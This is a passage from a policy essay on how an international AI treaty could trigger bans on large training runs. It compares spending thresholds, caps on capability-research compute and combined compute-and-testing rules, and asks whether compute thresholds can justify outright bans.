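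A threshold based on a company's annual spending works well for duties such as security, risk assessments and whistleblower protection, but it is a poor trigger for a ban. If the threshold were $1 billion, a company that spent $900 million would be exempt. At MIRI's 2025 figure of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $900 million would pay for a training run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold low enough to prevent this would also cover companies that had no interest in training large models.

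Spending would also be difficult to check. Listed American companies publish audited accounts, but military laboratories don't, and a government can spread one project across several agencies. The same chips and staff also cost different amounts in different countries. A rival state can look for data centres from the air, but it can't detect false accounts that way.

#### Compute used for capability research

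In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent then goes to serving customers. This addresses a gap in limits on individual training runs, which still allow a company to find better algorithms through thousands of small experiments.

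Companies would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what code or model. They would sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and count any job that serves both purposes as capability research. Every two weeks or so, they would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen jobs from the other work. An outside auditor would check the results.

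Dean and Larsen say that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could rent computing elsewhere or label capability research as something else. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat, but nobody has yet tested this design on an uncooperative developer.

They also admit that capability research is hard to define. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Auditors from a friendly government might settle such cases by reading the code, but the United States and China would be reluctant to show each other their companies' research. Negotiators would also need to limit total chip-hours rather than a share, because 20 per cent of a much larger stock of chips could be more than 66 per cent of the present one.

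Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, prefers a cap on research compute to limits on loss, because limits on models let better algorithms accumulate, and a country that stole them could move ahead quickly. The same objection applies to a FLOP limit on each run. A cap on research compute would work well in a treaty alongside the training limit, particularly for the few large companies whose sites inspectors already visit.

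### Combining triggers

Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to ask whether compute or capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. But how regulators combine them matters a great deal. A treaty could ban only models that exceed the compute limit and fail a capability test, or it could ban any model that does either.

As an invented example, suppose a compute limit catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and 50 per cent of harmless ones, while tests catch 70 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

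| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | 80% | 50% |
| Banned only if both apply | 56% | 5% |
| Banned if either applies | 94% | 55% |

The second row shows the results of using compute as a first filter and then testing the models it catches. This rule spares nearly all harmless models, so it suits ordinary regulation, but it misses more dangerous ones than either measure alone. It also means that nobody can decide whether to ban a large model until developers have trained it, so anyone who fears that the model may be impossible to contain would have to reject the rule.

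The last row suits a treaty against superintelligence better. Nobody could train above the limit, and the smaller models that the treaty allows would also be tested. The tests would fit between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft already lets inspectors request copies of a model during training and order a pause. Testers should use plenty of inference compute and good tools, because a quick test would miss the gains Ord describes. Loss could serve as an easily measured warning sign in the same range. If a run reached a much lower loss than its compute and approved methods should allow, inspectors would have reason to look for a forbidden technique.

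### Can a filter justify a ban?

Most research in favour of compute thresholds defends them as filters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a simple but imprecise way to select models for evaluation and reporting. It also notes that a group of influential scholars in China supports such thresholds, which is mildly encouraging for a treaty. But the case for thresholds as filters doesn't carry over to a ban, because under a ban no later evaluation would clear the harmless models.

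MIRI itself says that none of the dozens of models above the 10^24 limit in 2025 was dangerous in the relevant sense, so the limit predicts very poorly whether a particular model is dangerous. Drafters can't defend the ban by pointing to a correlation between compute and risk.

Drafters of an AI treaty can defend a compute threshold as a rule that people can follow and enforce, even if it blocks some harmless training runs. A drink-driving limit also stops many people who would have got home safely. Legislators accept this because drivers can know the limit beforehand, police can measure blood alcohol, and there is good evidence that accidents become more likely as drinking increases. A compute threshold has the first two advantages at declared sites. For the link to harm, drafters have only an argument that a very capable model could do irreversible harm and that more compute makes such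 a model more likely.

For someone who accepts that argument, compute is still the best main trigger, because no alternative lets a rival state refuse a run before it starts. But that case depends on the ban holding back dangerous abilities. If testers found those abilities in models trained with 10^23 FLOP, the ban at 10^24 would be just as burdensome but no longer serve most of its purpose. Lowering the threshold might help for a while, but governments would have to rely increasingly on restricting research and access to existing models.
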